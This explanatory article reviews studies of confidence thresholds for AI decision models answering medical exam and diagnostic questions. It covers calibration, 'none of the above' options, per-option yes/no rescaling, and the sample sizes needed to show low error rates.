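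GPT-6 Luna, by contrast, was underconfident on the rheumatology exam. It was right 97.7% of the time in both Spanish and English, but its average probability was only 0.93 in Spanish and 0.91 in English. The threshold would have sent 37 Spanish answers and 45 English answers to a person, but only three of those Spanish answers and four of those English answers were wrong. Underconfidence like this wastes staff time without letting errors through. The same model was overconfident on the diagnostic cases, with an average probability of 0.70 and an accuracy of 63.5%, so a threshold lowered to suit exam questions would be too low for those cases.

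The comparison with GPT-6 Sol shows that better calibration doesn't necessarily save more work. On the general exam questions, Jev had an ECE of 0.063 and GPT-6 Sol 0.146. Three quarters of GPT-6 Sol's errors had a probability of at least 0.90, compared with one in seven of Jev's. But when Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho set each model's threshold so that it accepted about half the questions, both models were right on about 94% of those they accepted. GPT-6 Sol made fewer errors overall, which made up for its poorer ranking. It needed a much higher threshold, which an operator could find only with marked answers.

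### When no option is right

A decision model has to choose from the listed options even if none of them is right. In 18 of the rheumatology study's 70 cases, no option named the right diagnosis, so every answer was wrong. A confidence threshold of 0.90 would have accepted one of these wrong answers each from Jev, GPT-6 Luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and GPT-6 Sol with reasoning. It would have accepted seven from Laya, a small open model that did no better than chance on the other cases, and none from Cloudflare's model, Clef.

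So few answers pass the threshold on these cases that one accepted error in 18 makes a visible difference. Across all 70 cases, 11 of Jev's 14 accepted answers were right (79%), as were 21 of GPT-6 Luna's 23 (91%) and 23 of GPT-6 Sol's 24 (96%).

Madrid-García and colleagues then added "None of the above" to every list. In the 18 cases where no listed diagnosis was right, GPT-6 Luna chose it 4 times and Microsoft-Decision-1 3 times, while Jev, Clef and GPT-6 Sol never did. Laya chose it in 9 of them, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where a listed diagnosis was right. The options were diagnoses that AI systems had proposed for the same patients in an earlier study, so all of those systems had missed these 18 cases, which makes them an unusually hard test.

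In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer with "none of the above" in 2,382 clinical questions. The model Jev chose the new option about 66% of the time. Even among questions it had originally answered correctly, it failed to choose the new option in three out of ten.

Giving the models an "I don't know" option helped little. In the tests by Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, it was the right answer to 162 questions, but Jev chose it for 17 and GPT-6 Sol for 14. Of the 162 questions, 100 concerned an organ that doesn't exist, and Jev picked an ordinary medical answer for 52 of those. Neither model was warned that some questions might be unanswerable. Asking separately whether the text contains enough information might work better, but these studies didn't test that.

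### The same model asked in two ways

Du and colleagues also tested whether the form of the question affects what a threshold achieves. They used 8,742 items from 15 medical datasets, including triage messages, clinical notes and tables of measurements, and two versions of Jev. In the usual form, the model divides its probability among all the options at once. In the other, it answers a yes-or-no question about each option separately, and the software then rescales the results to add up to 1:

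$$\tilde p_k = \frac{q_k}{\sum_j q_j}$$

Here $q_k$ is the probability of "yes" for option $k$. If appendicitis gets 0.84 and three other diagnoses get 0.02 each, the total is 0.90, and dividing 0.84 by that total gives appendicitis about 0.93.

With the usual form, 40% to 42% of Jev's answers had a confidence of 0.90 or above, and only about 80% of those were right. With separate questions, only 19% to 25% reached 0.90, but 90% to 97% of those were right, depending on the version. Much of the gain came from accepting fewer answers. When Du and colleagues took the most confident quarter of answers under each form, accuracy was 90% to 92% with separate questions and 90% with the usual form. The advantage of separate questions was clearer among the most confident 5%, where accuracy was over 99%, compared with 94% to 95% with the usual form.

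Separate questions do not help every model. With them, accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers from D3-27B, an open decision model, fell from 97.9% to 91.5%. An operator who changes the form of a question therefore needs to test the threshold again, even if overall accuracy stays the same.

In the usual form, the older version of Jev gave 1,819 answers a probability of 1, and 102 of them (5.6%) were wrong. The service rounds probabilities to two decimals, so no threshold could separate these errors from the other 1,717 answers.

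Rescaling can also make a wrong answer look likely when no option is right. Suppose the separate questions give a probability of 0.09 for one diagnosis and a total of 0.01 for the others. Rescaling raises the first diagnosis to 0.90, which passes the threshold. Software could keep the total from before rescaling, here only 0.10, because a low total might be a sign that no option is right.

### What exam questions leave out

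Exam writers include the relevant facts, leave out most of the irrelevant ones and make sure that one option is best. A patient's record may contain contradictions or lack the information needed to settle the question. Clinicians also usually start without a list of options. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite an earlier result in which OpenAI's o1 got 62% of the hard diagnostic cases right with four options and 31% without them.

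The tests may also have been in the models' training data, since the exam questions are public and 60 of the 70 rheumatology cases come from published reports. If a model has memorized an answer, its confidence may be high and justified on the test without being high or justified for a new patient.

Exams count all errors equally, although missing a penicillin allergy is worse than assigning the wrong billing code. A threshold improves care only if the staff who receive the doubtful cases have time for them and handle them well, and none of these four studies measured that.

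None of them tested a threshold in live medical use either. Freyer and colleagues say the medical evaluation of decision models is still at an early stage. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite a 2023 study of other kinds of diagnostic AI, in which sending uncertain cases to clinicians improved accuracy and reduced the clinicians' workload. That result doesn't show how well a language model's or decision model's probabilities would work for choosing which cases to send.

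Suppliers suggest many uses outside medicine. Ollama (2026), which makes software for running models on one's own computer, lists sorting support tickets and moderating content. The accuracy figures in its announcement come from public datasets, not live use. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes a support example in which Jev estimates whether a customer wants a refund, while ordinary code checks eligibility and limits the amount. The example is illustrative and includes no measured error rate, but the design is sensible because the fixed limit holds even when the model is confidently wrong.

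### Setting a threshold

An operator first has to decide how much risk of error to accept. Let $C$ be the cost of a wrong answer, $c$ the cost of having a person answer instead, and $r$ the chance that the person gets it wrong. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, accepting it costs $(1-p)C$ on average, and sending it to a person costs $c + rC$. Accepting is cheaper when

$$1 - p \;<\; \frac{c}{C} + r$$

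If an error costs 50 times as much as a review and the reviewer is never wrong, the software should accept an answer without review only if its chance of error is below 2%. If the reviewer gets 3% of these questions wrong, the limit rises to 5%.

The 5% limit applies to each answer, so the average error rate over all accepted answers can be misleading. Lowering Jev's threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 on the exam questions raises that average only from 1.7% to 2.9%. But 14 of the 118 answers this adds (12%) are wrong, so it would be cheaper to send those 118 to a person.

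The operator needs a random sample of real cases to choose a threshold, with the same prompts and options that the system will use. Experts should decide the right answers without seeing the model's answers. The operator should choose the threshold on one part of the sample and measure the final error rate on another, because a threshold tends to perform better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones. The study by Bentegeac and colleagues used the same cases for both steps.

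### How many marked answers a low error rate needs

A small test can easily miss a high error rate. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 20 still has a 36% chance of containing no errors, since $0.95^{20}$ is about 0.36. To rule out an error rate of $e$ or more with 95% confidence, the chance of seeing no errors at that rate has to be at most 5%:

$$(1-e)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{3}{e}$$

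A limit of 1% therefore takes 299 accepted answers without a single error, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the sample does contain errors, it has to be larger. The general condition for $k$ errors is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, e^i (1-e)^{n-i} \le 0.05$$

which gives these sample sizes:

| Error rate to rule out | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
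| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The operator has to fix the sample size in advance, because adding answers until the test passes makes it too lenient.

These numbers include only answers above the threshold. Jev accepted 69% of the exam questions in the study by Freyer and colleagues, so getting 299 accepted answers would take about 430 questions. It accepted only a quarter of the rheumatology cases, so the same test would take about 1,200 cases. Running the model on all of them takes little work, and the experts have to mark only the accepted answers for this test.

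By this standard, some published results are less conclusive than they look. All 127 of GPT-6 Luna's accepted answers to the English rheumatology questions were right, which rules out error rates above about 2.3% but not a rate of 1% or 2%. Jev made 15 errors in 877 answers, which gives a 95% interval of 1.0% to 2.8%, so even this larger test doesn't establish an error rate below 2%.

Jev had two accepted errors in each language on the rheumatology exam, and one of them may be due to an outdated answer key. The question, from 2011–2012, was about preventing hip fractures. The key gives physical activity as the answer, but Jev chose bisphosphonates, a class of bone-strengthening drugs, as did GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Madrid-García and colleagues note that the key may no longer reflect current practice. If Jev was right, it had only one accepted error in each language.

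The sample also has to contain the same mix of cases as the real work. Suppose Jev's accepted answers have an error rate of 1.7% on simple questions and 24% on complex diagnoses, as in the exam and diagnostic tests. If one accepted answer in five concerns a complex diagnosis, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1.7% + 0.2 × 24%, or about 6%. An operator can detect such differences by testing each kind of case separately. When Du and colleagues asked Jev about each option separately, 70% to 78% of the answers with confidence above 0.90 came from just two of the 15 datasets, both easy for Jev, so the overall error rate is weak evidence about the other 13.

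Confidence thresholds need to be retested for each new model, even a more accurate one. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports results for several sizes of the Kev model on 200 Chinese medical questions. The largest got 76% right and the smallest 33.5%, but the largest had more than twice the calibration error of the smallest (0.145 compared with 0.066).

Suppliers can also change a model without notice, so checking has to continue after launch. Recidiviz, a nonprofit that makes software for the US criminal justice system, describes this practice in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*. An automated check grades the AI system's outputs, and people still review every poorly graded output after full release. With a confidence threshold, reviewers also need to mark a random sample of the accepted answers, because otherwise they never see the confident errors. A weekly sample of 50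 would almost certainly contain an error if the error rate had risen to 10%, but distinguishing a rate of 4% from one of 2% would take many weeks.
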